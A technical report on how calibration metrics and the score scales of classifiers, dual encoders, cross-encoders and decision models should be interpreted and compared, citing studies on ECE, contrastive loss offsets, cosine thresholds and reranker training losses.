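*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how accuracy affects the calibration metrics of large language models. It begins with a model that has the same confidence q in every answer and is right with frequency a. The model's ECE is |a − q|, and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). If two such models always have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 97% and 90% of the time, their ECEs are 0.02 and 0.09 and their Brier scores are 0.030 and 0.098. Yang and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because the models express confidence in the same way and differ only in how often they are right.

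A user who reads a score of 0.99 as a probability is misled less by the model that is right 97% of the time than by the less accurate one, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures this difference. Comparing the two models' ECE is unfair only if the question is how well each model's confidence reflects its own mistakes.

Their framework, accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE), offers three ways to compare two models:

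- Distribution alignment gives more weight to the errors of the more accurate model, until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's.
- Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered wrongly.
- Candidate alignment has both models rate the same set of answers.

Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of open models on five sets of questions, using three ways of obtaining a confidence, for a total of 120 comparisons. The models in each pair differed in size or in how much they reasoned before answering. In 72% of the comparisons, at least one form of alignment reversed the ECE ranking. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points.

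The study did not include encoders or classical classifiers, but the gap between the two is often that large. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared RoBERTa with logistic regression on TF-IDF weights. RoBERTa's macro-F1, the average F1 score across classes, was more than 10 points higher on 9 of 22 datasets. Six of those nine were sentiment datasets. Logistic regression scored higher on two topic datasets, including newsgroup posts (89.4 against 86.8).

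A reversal does not prove that the original ranking was wrong. The two corrected models from the example are both perfectly calibrated. Distribution alignment lowers the transformer's weighted accuracy to 80% but leaves its confidence at 0.97, so its ECE rises to 0.17 while the logistic regression's stays at 0. Instance alignment favors the transformer instead. If the transformer's 30 errors are a random subset of the logistic regression's 200, the models share 800 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, so both are right on 96% of these texts. The transformer's ECE is then below 0.01, but the logistic regression's is 0.14. Selecting or weighting texts by whether the models got them right changes the frequencies that calibrated scores are supposed to match. Distribution alignment, which Yang and colleagues recommend as the default, therefore has the same weakness as the Balanced Brier Score.

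Instance alignment is still useful for studying shared mistakes. If both models misclassify the same 30 texts, one with an average confidence of 0.99 and the other with 0.67, the difference in confidence cannot be due to one model getting easier texts.

In relevance scoring, all the models score the same query-passage pairs, so their candidates are already aligned. If the event being predicted is "this passage is relevant" rather than "this model's prediction is correct", its prevalence is also the same for every model. An accurate model can still have a low ECE just because it makes few mistakes, but the models' Brier scores and log losses are directly comparable.

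### A protocol for a fair comparison

All models should get the same labelled pairs, split by query, and the same total number of labels, including those used to choose settings, decide when to stop training and recalibrate. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Linear Classifier* that developers usually add the validation data back in before training the final linear model, but often use it only to choose settings for BERT. With a budget of 5,000 labels, 1,000 of them for validation, the linear model would then train on 5,000 examples and BERT on 4,000. Either practice is acceptable if the evaluator reports it.

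Both models also need proper tuning. Lin and colleagues compared BERT with linear support vector machines on legal texts. The table shows micro-F1 scores for one set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all labels.

| Model | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT, first 512 tokens only | 61.9 |
| Support vector machine | 64.0 |
| Support vector machine, tuned thresholds | 68.6 |
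| BERT, document split into segments | 71.2 |

By default, BERT reads only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so it missed most of the text in longer documents. An evaluator who used the default would have concluded that the support vector machine was better. On US Supreme Court cases, however, the support vector machine scored higher even when BERT read the documents in segments (78.1 against 68.3).

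In a calibration study, the evaluator should treat the logistic regression as carefully as the encoder and choose its penalty by log loss, not F1. Cunha and colleagues tried values of C (higher values mean weaker penalties) only up to 1 for logistic regression, but up to 8,192 for support vector machines. A limit on C that suits F1 could leave a logistic regression underconfident, so it is worth measuring the baseline's calibration rather than assuming it.

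The evaluator then reports each model's results before and after recalibration, using the same method and held-out labels for all models. The native results show whether the scores are usable without correction. The recalibrated results show which model would give the best probabilities after a simple correction. If an encoder has a higher AUC but a worse log loss than logistic regression, and recalibration reverses the log loss ranking, the encoder's main problem was the scale of its scores. If its log loss is still worse after recalibration despite the higher AUC, the correction may not fit, or the encoder may separate pairs poorly in the score range that matters most.

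AUC alone would not reveal any of these problems, because recalibrating the scores with a strictly increasing function does not change it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* argues for the Brier score and log loss when the decision threshold is uncertain or prevalence varies, but found that papers at major machine learning conferences rely mostly on accuracy and AUC. Log loss and the Brier score are worth reporting together because they penalize extreme errors differently. A reliability diagram, with a separate figure for the scores above the reading threshold, shows which score ranges are miscalibrated.

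The protocol ends with a test on texts from a different source. The evaluator first applies the recalibration fitted on the original source unchanged, as happens when nobody has labels for the new texts, and then refits it with a small number of labels from the new source, for example 200 for each model. If only the encoder improves a lot, its advantage in the new domain depends on having those labels. Because fine-tuning results vary between runs, the evaluator should train the encoder several times with different random seeds. Confidence intervals for differences between models should come from resampling queries.

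### Logistic regression on frozen encoder vectors

Fine-tuned BERT differs from logistic regression on word counts in both its features and the way it is trained. A developer can separate the effects of these differences with a third model, a logistic regression trained on vectors from a pretrained encoder whose weights are left unchanged. If this model is well calibrated but the fine-tuned encoder is not, fine-tuning caused the miscalibration. If both are overconfident on a new source, the encoder's features are the more likely cause.

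The model has one weight for each position in the vector, usually 768 for a BERT-sized encoder, while full fine-tuning adjusts 110 million weights. If its weights are penalized, training has a single best solution, so the random seed does not affect the result. But the model is not automatically calibrated. With 5,000 labelled pairs, it has about 6.5 examples per feature, so the penalty matters as much as it does for a model trained on word counts.

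For query-passage pairs, the developer also has to choose the features. With a dual encoder, they could be the position-by-position products of the query and passage vectors, whose sum is the dot product. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each position, whereas the dot product weights them all equally. With a cross-encoder, the vector at the [CLS] position already represents the pair.

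*Contextualization with SPLADE for High Recall Retrieval* (2024) tested a related model for document review. SPLADE is an encoder that represents a text by weights for vocabulary words, including words not in the text. The paper combined these weights with BM25 weights in a logistic regression and reported a large reduction in review costs. This makes the design competitive for ranking, but the results don't show how accurate its probabilities are.

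### BERT against logistic regression in document review

In technology-assisted review, a model helps people find nearly all the documents in a collection that are relevant to, for example, a lawsuit or a systematic review of medical research. Reviewers label a batch of documents, the model learns from them and scores the rest, and the scores determine the next batch. Each model is used for only one project. Commercial software has mostly used linear models such as logistic regression.

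In *Goldilocks*, Yang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021) simulated such reviews with BERT and with logistic regression on word features. They used 45 topics in about 161,000 news stories and 44 topics in about 137,000 emails to and from former Florida governor Jeb Bush. Each review started with one relevant document and added 200 labelled documents per round. Before the reviews, they trained BERT to fill in hidden words in the collection itself.

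The workload of a review was the number of training documents plus the number of further documents that reviewers had to read, in order of score, to find 80% of the relevant ones. A second calculation counted each training document ten times. The table shows BERT's workload divided by logistic regression's, after BERT had made five practice passes over the collection. Values below 1 favour BERT.

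| Collection | Documents chosen for labelling | All documents cost the same | Training documents cost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Scores nearest 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| News | Highest scores | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| Emails | Scores nearest 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.32 |
| Emails | Highest scores | 3.26 | 1.58 |

Only the 16% saving (0.84) was statistically significant. The large average ratios for emails probably come from a few topics on which BERT did very badly. BERT took about 18 hours per review, not counting the practice passes, while logistic regression took less than half a minute.

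Yang, MacAvaney and colleagues attribute the difference between the collections to BERT's pretraining on books and Wikipedia, which are more like news than like emails about Florida politics. Topic difficulty could also explain it. On news, BERT helped most with topics that were hard for logistic regression, and saved up to 41% on hard topics of medium frequency. On emails, logistic regression already did so well that BERT had little room to improve on it. When logistic regression was trained on the highest-scoring documents, 90% of its top R documents were relevant, where R is the number of relevant documents in the collection. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it had only one collection of each kind.

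*A Reproducibility Study of Goldilocks* (Mao, Koopman and Zuccon, 2024) revisited the method with systematic literature reviews as its main example. Both studies concern how to reduce the number of documents that people have to read, and both measured ranking and review cost, not calibration. The cost calculation in *Goldilocks* assumes the review stops exactly when 80% of the relevant documents have been found, so it depends only on the order of the final scores. A real reviewer does not know when the target has been reached. Some stopping rules estimate this from the scores, so calibration matters for those rules.

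Calibration can also affect which documents the reviewers label. If they choose the documents with the highest scores, only the ranking matters. If they choose those with scores nearest 0.5, a correction for prevalence would change the selection, because it shifts every logit by the same amount. Temperature scaling would not, because dividing every logit by the same number leaves the same documents closest to 0.5.

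Even logistic regression may be poorly calibrated in such a review. Its mean score on the training documents matches the share of them that are relevant, and both ways of choosing them usually pick far more relevant documents than a random sample would. Its scores can still be right for the unread documents if the model fits well across the whole collection, but training does not ensure this. To compare the calibration of BERT and logistic regression in document review, an evaluator would need labels for a separate random sample of the collection. At a prevalence of 1%, a sample of 1,000 documents would contain only about ten relevant ones, so a precise comparison would require either a much larger sample or one with extra high-scoring documents, weighted to match the collection.

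## What the cosine score of a dual encoder means

Logistic regression and BERT classifiers learn from yes-or-no labels. Most dual encoders instead learn to pick out the relevant passage from a set, which constrains the differences between a query's scores but not their absolute values. A cosine of 0.8 can therefore mean a good match for one query and a poor one for another, and its meaning varies even more between encoders.

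### The contrastive loss

The usual training objective is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* and which the survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) describes as common for search. Let s(q,d) be the score of passage d for query q, and let S be a set that contains one relevant passage d⁺ and a number of non-relevant ones, called negatives. The loss for the query is

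L = −ln [ e^(s(q,d⁺)/τ) / Σ_{d in S} e^(s(q,d)/τ) ]

The temperature τ is a small positive number that the developer usually chooses. The fraction is a softmax over the passages in S, so the loss is low when the relevant passage scores well above the others. In the toy example from the first section, the three Berlin passages had cosines of 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60. At a temperature of 0.1, their softmax shares are 0.81, 0.16 and 0.02, and the loss is −ln 0.81 = 0.21.

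If the encoder lowered all three cosines by 0.30, to 0.66, 0.50 and 0.30, the loss would still be 0.21. Adding a number g(q) to every score of a query q multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by e^(g(q)/τ), which cancels. A dual encoder that uses dot products can produce such a shift with one extra vector dimension that holds 1 for every passage and g(q) for the query.

Sheikholeslami, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing What Matters*, give an example in which the scores rank the passages correctly for each of two questions, but no single threshold separates relevant from irrelevant passages. The relevant passage for a question about the seasons scores 0.82, lower than the irrelevant passages for a question about the colour of the sky. They also prove that large enough random offsets can push the AUC over all queries arbitrarily close to 0.5 without changing the contrastive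 loss.

### The ideal score

Suppose the relevant passage in S comes from p(d|q), the distribution of relevant passages for the query, and the negatives come from p(d), the distribution of all passages. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that passage dᵢ is the relevant one is

P(i) = p(dᵢ|q) Π_{j≠i} p(dⱼ) / Σ_k [ p(d_k|q) Π_{j≠k} p(dⱼ) ]

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by the product of all p(dⱼ) gives

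P(i) = r(q,dᵢ) / Σ_k r(q,d_k), where r(q,d) = p(d|q) / p(d)

The ratio r says how much more common the passage is among relevant passages for this query than among passages in general. InfoNCE is the log loss for guessing which passage is relevant, so it is lowest when the softmax shares equal these probabilities. That happens when e^(s/τ) is proportional to r, and the factor of proportionality can be different for each query. The ideal score is therefore

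s(q,d) = τ [ ln r(q,d) + c(q) ]

Van den Oord and colleagues derived the proportionality and noted that it does not depend on the number of negatives. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) made the free term c(q) explicit and concluded that InfoNCE cannot recover the ratio itself.

Turning the ideal score into a probability of relevance takes one more step. Let π(q) be the share of passages in the pool that are relevant to the query. If relevant passages in the pool resemble those used in training, Bayes' theorem gives P(relevant | q,d) = π(q) · r(q,d), or

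ln P(relevant | q,d) = s(q,d)/τ + ln π(q) − c(q)

Converting even a perfect dual encoder's score into a probability of relevance thus requires both the prior π(q) and the offset c(q) for each query. The prior matters even when the offset is known. If r is 1,000, the probability is 0.5 when 5 of 10,000 passages are relevant to the query, but 0.1 when only one is.

The correction for prevalence in the first section shifts all logits in a pool by one constant, but here each query needs a different constant. A recalibration function that takes only the cosine as input cannot vary its correction by query. Suppose two queries have equally many pairs with a cosine of 0.8, and 90% of these pairs are relevant for one query and 10% for the other. A function fitted to both queries returns 0.5 at that cosine, which is calibrated for the combined pool but wrong by 40 percentage points for each query.

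### Temperature and the size of a gap

Within one query, the unknown constants cancel. For an ideal encoder, the odds that the first of two passages is the relevant one, rather than the second, are e^(gap/τ), where the gap is the first passage's cosine minus the second's and τ is the temperature. If the passages score 0.82 and 0.80, the odds are e² ≈ 7.4 to 1 at a temperature of 0.01, but only e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 to 1 at 0.05. Odds of 1,000 to 1 require a gap of about 0.07 at the lower temperature and 0.35 at the higher one.

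Both temperatures are in use. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025), a paper on training retrievers, calls 0.01 common practice. In *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, an online discussion of the encoder E5, one of E5's developers gives 0.05 as the default for sentence-transformers models. Anyone who compares cosine gaps across two encoders therefore has to know the temperature of each. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) states more generally that with a temperature other than 1, the score recovers the logarithm of the ratio only up to an offset and a scale.

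These factors apply to an encoder that has minimized its loss on unlimited data. A real encoder may overstate them, for the same reason that a fine-tuned classifier becomes overconfident.

### Bounded cosines

Cosine lies between −1 and 1, but ln r is unbounded. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) points out that cosine therefore cannot match every true value of ln r, yet it gives better representations than the unbounded dot product. The paper takes this as a sign that good representations do not require an accurate estimate of the ratio.

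A low temperature removes most of the limit on range. At τ = 1, the ratios for two passages can differ by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4, but at τ = 0.01 the largest possible factor is e²⁰⁰. A trained encoder can still miss the ideal score for two reasons given in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024). A few hundred numbers per text may not be enough to express the ratio for every possible pair, and training may stop short of the best solution.

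The bounds on cosine only weakly constrain the offset. If a query's highest cosine is 0.95, all its scores could still rise by 0.05. At a temperature of 0.01, that rise multiplies the implied ratio by e⁵, or about 150.

### How the choice of negatives changes the score

The derivation assumed that negatives are random passages. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, analyse negatives drawn from any fixed distribution n(d). Their method subtracts ln n(d) from each score during training, so that the score estimates ln p(d|q) up to a constant that depends on the query. Without the subtraction, the score estimates ln[p(d|q)/n(d)], which measures how much more common a passage is among relevant passages than among the negatives.

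Hard negatives are non-relevant passages that a retriever ranks highly for the same query, so the distribution of negatives, n, also depends on the query. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* takes up to 19 of them from the top 20 passages of the retriever being trained. Suppose a passage is 1,000 times as common among relevant passages for the query as in the whole collection, but hard-negative search picks it 200 times as often as random sampling. If all negatives came from that search, the ideal ratio would fall from 1,000 to 5. The reduction varies by passage, so a per-query constant cannot correct it, and a score gap of 0.02 no longer corresponds to a fixed factor in the odds of relevance.

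Developers accept this because hard negatives improve rankings. *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (Zhang and Stratos, 2021) treats the contrastive loss as an approximation to a softmax over all passages, and shows that drawing negatives in proportion to the model's own probabilities reduces the bias of the loss gradient.

Training can also lower the scores of passages that are relevant to many queries. To save computation, developers often use the relevant passages of other queries in the same batch as negatives, so these passages appear as negatives more often. *Correcting the LogQ Correction* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, describes how this penalises popular items and how engineers compensate by subtracting the log probability that an item appears in the batch. Without the correction, appearing ten times as often as another passage lowers a passage's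 logit by ln 10 ≈ 2.3 relative to the other's, or its cosine by 0.023 at a temperature of 0.01. The paper adds that the standard correction is inexact because it treats the relevant item as a random draw, although that item is always in the set.

### Losses that make queries comparable

Some losses tie the scores of different queries together. The image-text encoder CLIP uses a two-way version of InfoNCE, in which one softmax compares the passages (for CLIP, the images) for each query and another compares the queries for each passage. Raising all the scores of a single query now changes the loss, because it raises that query's probability in the second softmax for every passage. Uesaka and colleagues restate a proof that the loss reaches its minimum when s/τ equals ln r plus one constant for all pairs. This removes the per-query offset, but the prior π(q) still varies.

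Ryu and colleagues add one more possible answer to the training task, that none of the passages is relevant. The softmax share of passage i becomes e^(sᵢ/τ) / (ν + Σ_k e^(s_k/τ)), where ν is a positive constant. Adding the same amount to every score now changes the shares, because ν stays fixed, so the ideal e^(s/τ) is r itself. This change made their estimates of mutual information much more accurate but did not improve the learned representations on other tasks, so a developer who only needs a ranking has little reason to adopt it.

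A binary loss, which classifies each pair separately as relevant or not, also fixes the level of the score. The ideal logit is ln r plus the log odds that a training pair is relevant. Ma and Collins show that the binary loss is guaranteed to find the right model only if the scores can absorb a separate normalising constant for each query, a condition the ranking loss does not need.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues propose a loss based on AUC. It compares a relevant passage d⁺ for one query with a non-relevant passage d⁻ that may belong to another:

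L = −ln σ( [s(q₁,d⁺) − s(q₂,d⁻)] / τ )

They prove that 1 − AUC, computed over pairs from all queries, is at most the average of this loss divided by ln 2. A low enough loss therefore guarantees that relevant pairs usually score higher than non-relevant ones, even when the pairs come from different queries.

The small encoder MiniLM was trained with each loss in six settings that varied the batch size and the number of hard negatives. AUC was 0.88 to 0.92 with the contrastive loss and 0.96 to 0.97 with the new loss. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, was slightly lower with the new loss (0.53 to 0.54 against 0.54 to 0.56). Since the order within queries did not improve, the higher AUC most likely comes from better alignment between queries, as the theory predicts.

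The gain was smaller on datasets not used in training. Three encoders of different sizes, trained on sentence pairs and tested on 14 such datasets, had average AUCs of 0.51, 0.54 and 0.61 with the contrastive loss and 0.54, 0.58 and 0.65 with the new loss. These values are low partly because the test negatives were the 500 highest-scoring other passages for each query.

AUC measures discrimination, although Sheikholeslami and colleagues call it a calibration metric and describe their retrievers as better calibrated. Adding 0.1 to every score would change neither the AUC nor their new loss. They report no ECE, Brier score or reliability diagram. Their results support using one threshold for all queries, which contrastive training does not justify, but don't show what share of the passages above that threshold is relevant.

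### A softmax over candidates

Some systems turn cosines into numbers that look like probabilities by applying the training softmax to the retrieved passages. Each number estimates how likely a passage is to be the relevant one, assuming that exactly one passage in the set is relevant, rather than how likely it is to be relevant at all. The numbers therefore add up to 1 even when no passage is relevant.

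In the Berlin example, at a temperature of 0.1, the museum passage has a share of 0.16 when the search also returns the population passage. If the search misses the population passage and returns only the other two, the museum passage's share rises to 0.88, although it answers the query no better than before.

A share can also be far too low. Adding 1,000 passages with a cosine of 0.50 lowers the population passage's share from 0.81 to 0.09, although its cosine is still 0.96. The "none of these" option of Ryu and colleagues would allow the shares to add up to less than 1, but only in an encoder trained with it.

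### Why unrelated texts can have high cosines

If text vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the cosines of unrelated texts would be close to 0. In 768 dimensions, a typical deviation would be about 1/√768, or 0.04. Real encoders often give far higher values. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) recounts Ethayarajh's (2019) finding that vectors from BERT and GPT-2 occupy a narrow cone, so even two random sentences have a high cosine.

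Contrastive training should counteract this. Wang and Isola (2020) proved that, as the number of negatives grows, the contrastive loss favours placing relevant pairs close together and spreading vectors evenly overall. *Isotropy-Optimized Contrastive Learning for Semantic Course Recommendation* (2026) found the expected change on a small scale. In plain BERT, randomly paired course descriptions had high cosines that varied little. After contrastive training, the average cosine was lower and the variation was greater.

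Hugging Face's *e5 large* page says that the cosines of E5, a contrastively trained encoder, fall between about 0.7 and 1.0, and attributes this to its low temperature of 0.01. Suppose one encoder gives cosines s between 0 and 1, and a second adds the same component to every text's vector, which turns each cosine into 0.7 + 0.3s. The differences between cosines shrink to 30% of their size. If the temperature τ also shrinks to 30%, from 0.05 to 0.015, then s/τ changes only by a constant and the loss stays the same. At a low temperature, an encoder can therefore separate passages well without spreading its vectors widely, and training does little to spread them further.

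In the online discussion of E5, a user tried to undo the effect by rescaling the cosines between "cat" and four words so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. The pair "cat" and "clock" then scored 0, and "cat" and "mouse" scored 0.20. As with the rescaled margins of support vector machines, such scores depend on the other items in the list.

A component that all texts share shifts the scores without changing their order. It is more harmful when a few coordinates of the vectors hold much of the variation between texts. Parupudi studied this problem in 19 encoders on seven datasets of sentence pairs. In ten encoders, no coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, and the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the correct labels by only 0.001 on average. In the other nine, comparing the ranks of the two vectors' entries instead of their values improved it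 by 0.053. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine recovered most of this difference.

Nine of the ten contrastively trained encoders, including E5-large, were in the well-spread group. E5-large's cosines can therefore be crowded between 0.7 and 1.0 and still order texts about as well as any simple alternative. The exception was E5-Mistral, so contrastive training does not guarantee that an encoder is well spread.

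### When cosine values are arbitrary

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves that for one kind of model, cosines can take almost any value. The model is matrix factorisation, a linear recommender method that predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the product of the two matrices that produce the vectors.

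In such a model, multiplying one coordinate of all item vectors by 3 and dividing the same coordinate of all user vectors by 3 leaves every dot product unchanged. The predictions and the penalty stay the same, but the cosines change. For example, two items with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but rescaling turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Steck and colleagues show that when the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one valid rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items 0.

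Whether the cosines are unique depends on the penalty used in training. If it penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately, the solution is unique up to rotations, which leave cosines unchanged. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but prove nothing about them. As a remedy, they suggest training on cosine directly.

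*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) develops that remedy. If training forces every vector to length 1, as most contrastive losses for text do, rescaling a position would generally change those lengths. Normalising after training on dot products is too late, because the arbitrary scale has already affected the directions. Bouhsine's proof omits some small or highly regular sets of vectors that keep length 1 after rescaling, but the conclusion holds when the vectors are many and varied.

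Cosines from an encoder trained on dot products can depend on an arbitrary rescaling of its embeddings. For example, Karpukhin and colleagues trained separate question and passage networks on dot products, so the cosine between two passages can change with this rescaling. Training on cosines avoids this problem, but the scores can still have an arbitrary offset for each query and a range that differs between encoders.

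### Six encoders against human ratings

In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) measured how much the range of cosine scores differs between six widely used encoders. The test used 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark, which people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Tacheny rescaled these ratings to between 0 and 1 and compared them with each encoder's cosines.

The encoders ordered the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86, but the same cosine corresponded to very different human ratings depending on the encoder. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had average human ratings of 0.70 to 0.76 for the first three encoders in the table, 0.63 for bge-base, and 0.19 to 0.21 for e5-base and gte-base.

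For each encoder, Tacheny then fitted an increasing function that maps cosines to human ratings, using 5,749 other pairs from the same benchmark. The table shows the results for a sigmoid. ECE here is the average gap, over ten bins, between the score and the mean human rating. Precision is the share of pairs scoring at least 0.8 that people also rated at least 0.8.

| Encoder | Pairs with cosine ≥ 0.8 | ECE, raw | ECE, mapped | Precision at 0.8, raw | Precision at 0.8, mapped |
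|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26% | 0.087 | 0.018 | 67% | 83% |
| all-MiniLM | 27% | 0.084 | 0.025 | 64% | 85% |
| all-mpnet | 18% | 0.042 | 0.039 | 73% | 80% |
| bge-base | 42% | 0.220 | 0.025 | 52% | 85% |
| e5-base | 83% | 0.354 | 0.016 | 30% | 85% |
| gte-base | 85% | 0.359 | 0.021 | 29% | 83% |

People rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 on the raw cosine is too strict for all-mpnet and too loose for e5-base and gte-base, where it accepts most pairs. Two functions more flexible than the sigmoid gave similar results, and the ECE after mapping was between 0.013 and 0.039 across all three. The sigmoid reduced the average difference between two encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.181 to 0.073, so most of the disagreement between encoders was due to scale. The difference could not fall to zero because increasing functions preserve order, and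 any two encoders ordered between 8% and 15% of all combinations of two pairs in opposite ways.

The new scale did not fit other ratings. When Tacheny applied the same functions to two datasets in which people had rated how related sentences are, the mapped scores were too low for all six encoders. They were still clearly better than the raw cosines for e5-base, whose ECE on STR-2022 fell from 0.340 to 0.140. For the first three encoders in the table, they were worse than the raw cosines on both datasets. The ECE of all-mpnet, for example, rose from 0.046 to 0.140 on STR-2022. Tacheny suspects that the different rating instructions caused the mismatch, though the sentences also differed. The encoders still agreed with each other much better than before the mapping, since all the scores had shifted in the same direction.

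The target in this study was graded similarity, not relevance. A mapped score of 0.8 predicts an average rating of 0.8, not that 80% of such pairs are relevant. Similarity and relevance can differ greatly in search. For example, "What is the population of Berlin?" is very similar to "How many people live in Berlin?" but does not answer the question. An evaluator who needs probabilities of relevance has to fit the function to relevance judgments. The study also pools all sentence pairs, so its low ECE values do not rule out large errors for individual queries.

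### Thresholds in semantic caches

A semantic cache stores a chatbot's answers and reuses one when a new question is close enough to an old one. Many caches apply a fixed cosine threshold, such as 0.8. With gte-base, that threshold would have accepted 85% of Tacheny's test pairs, most of which people did not consider very similar. Even a threshold on the mapped score does not control how often the cache returns a wrong answer, because very similar questions can need different answers, for example if they differ only in a year.

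Tacheny describes an alternative, vCache, by Schroeder and colleagues (2026), who point out that a predefined threshold does not guarantee that a reused answer is correct. Their system learns a separate threshold for each stored question. This suits contrastively trained encoders, because separate thresholds can account for differences in offset and prior between questions. However, the system needs evidence about correct and incorrect reuse for every stored question, and it has little for new or rarely asked ones.

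## What the scores of cross-encoders and decision models mean

A cross-encoder computes one score from the query and the passage together. This score can be a probability of relevance, but whether it is depends on the training loss. Some losses fix the level of the scores for every query, while others allow an arbitrary offset for each query, like the one that makes cosines hard to interpret. Developers of decision models promise calibrated probabilities, but independent tests have had mixed results.

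### What the training loss fixes

A pointwise loss treats every query-passage pair as a separate yes-or-no example. With log loss, the ideal score is the logit of the probability that such a pair is relevant in the training sample, and the developer decides what that sample contains. Suppose each query contributes one relevant passage and m non-relevant ones. Let f⁺(d|q) be the distribution of the relevant examples for query q, and f⁻(d|q) that of the non-relevant ones. By Bayes' theorem, the ideal logit is

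s(q,d) = ln [ f⁺(d|q) / f⁻(d|q) ] + ln(1/m)

The last term is the log odds of relevance in the sample. In *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026) trained two rerankers on one relevant and 15 non-relevant passages per query, so 6% of the training pairs were relevant, compared with about 25% of the test pairs. If the training and test data differed only in this share, the odds of relevance at a given score would be five times as high in the test data, and a pair scored 0.30 would have a 68% chance of being relevant. The larger reranker was indeed underconfident.

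The first term depends on how hard the non-relevant examples are. Suppose a reranker can recognise only whether a passage is on the query's topic. Suppose also that 90% of relevant passages are on topic, compared with 1% of randomly chosen non-relevant passages and 90% of the non-relevant passages that BM25 retrieves. If half the training pairs are relevant, the ideal score for an on-topic passage, which is its probability of relevance in the training sample, is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01) = 0.99 with random negatives and 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.50 with BM25 negatives.

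A pairwise loss compares a relevant passage d⁺ with a non-relevant passage d⁻ for the same query. The logistic version is

L = −ln σ( s(q,d⁺) − s(q,d⁻) )

If exactly one of two passages is relevant, the odds that it is the first are the first passage's ratio f⁺/f⁻ divided by the second's. The loss is lowest when the difference between the scores equals the logarithm of these odds, so the ideal score is

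s(q,d) = ln [ f⁺(d|q) / f⁻(d|q) ] + c(q)

where c(q) can be any number for each query. A listwise loss with a softmax over one relevant passage and several others, such as InfoNCE, has the same solution. Pointwise and ranking losses therefore agree on the first term. They differ in the constant, which a pointwise loss sets to the log odds of the training sample and a ranking loss leaves open.

For example, suppose a reranker gives one query's relevant passage a logit of 3 and its non-relevant passage a logit of 1. For another query, the corresponding logits are −1 and −3. The pairwise loss is the same for both queries because both differences are 2. The sigmoid turns the logits into 0.95 and 0.73 for the first query and 0.27 and 0.05 for the second. A threshold of 0.5 would keep both passages of the first query and neither of the second, although each query has one relevant passage. Only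 the sigmoid of a difference has a meaning here. σ(2) = 0.88 is the probability that the higher-scoring passage is the relevant one.

Because one network scores all queries, the offsets in a real reranker probably vary less than the loss permits, but measuring how much less requires labelled data. A user also cannot infer the training loss from how the trained model scores passages. Tatar and Şener point out that RankT5 scores each passage independently but was trained with pairwise and listwise losses. Some developers combine different kinds of loss. Dinzinger and colleagues added a yes-or-no log loss to a listwise loss so that the output would be a meaningful probability. The listwise loss stays the same when all of a query's scores shift by the same amount, so only the log loss determines their level.

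### From answer tokens to a score

monoT5 is a cross-encoder built on a text-generating model. Its developers trained it to answer "true" or "false" for each query and passage, and its score uses only the logits of these two words. As with the "yes" and "no" of the Qwen3 reranker, the probability p of "true" is the sigmoid of their difference. With logits of 3 and 1, p is 0.88. Software often returns the logarithm of p instead, here −0.13, which preserves the ranking. Anyone who mistakes this number for a logit and applies a sigmoid gets 0.47, and can never get more than 0.5. Even the correct p is a pointwise score, so it reflects the prevalence and difficulty of the training pairs.

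A language model that was not trained on relevance can produce a score in the same way. In *Build your own decision model*, Tahir (2026) blocks every output of a small Qwen model except the permitted options and reads their probabilities. Tahir warns that without further training, these numbers probably reflect confidence about the next token, not the chance that the answer is correct. Training a model to follow instructions can also make its answer probabilities less reliable. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) cites OpenAI's result that such post-training raised GPT-4's ECE from 0.007 to 0.074 on part of the knowledge test MMLU.

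### Probabilities over relevance levels

TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first decision model, in September 2026. Models from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI followed within weeks (Saha, 2026, *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*). Jev accepts yes-or-no questions, choices between named options, and "score" questions with ordered levels. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows a score question about how frustrated a customer is, with levels from 0 (calm) to 3 (angry). Jev gave level 2 ("frustrated") a probability of 0.66, and the expected level was 2.34, which implies that the remaining 0.34 went to level 3.

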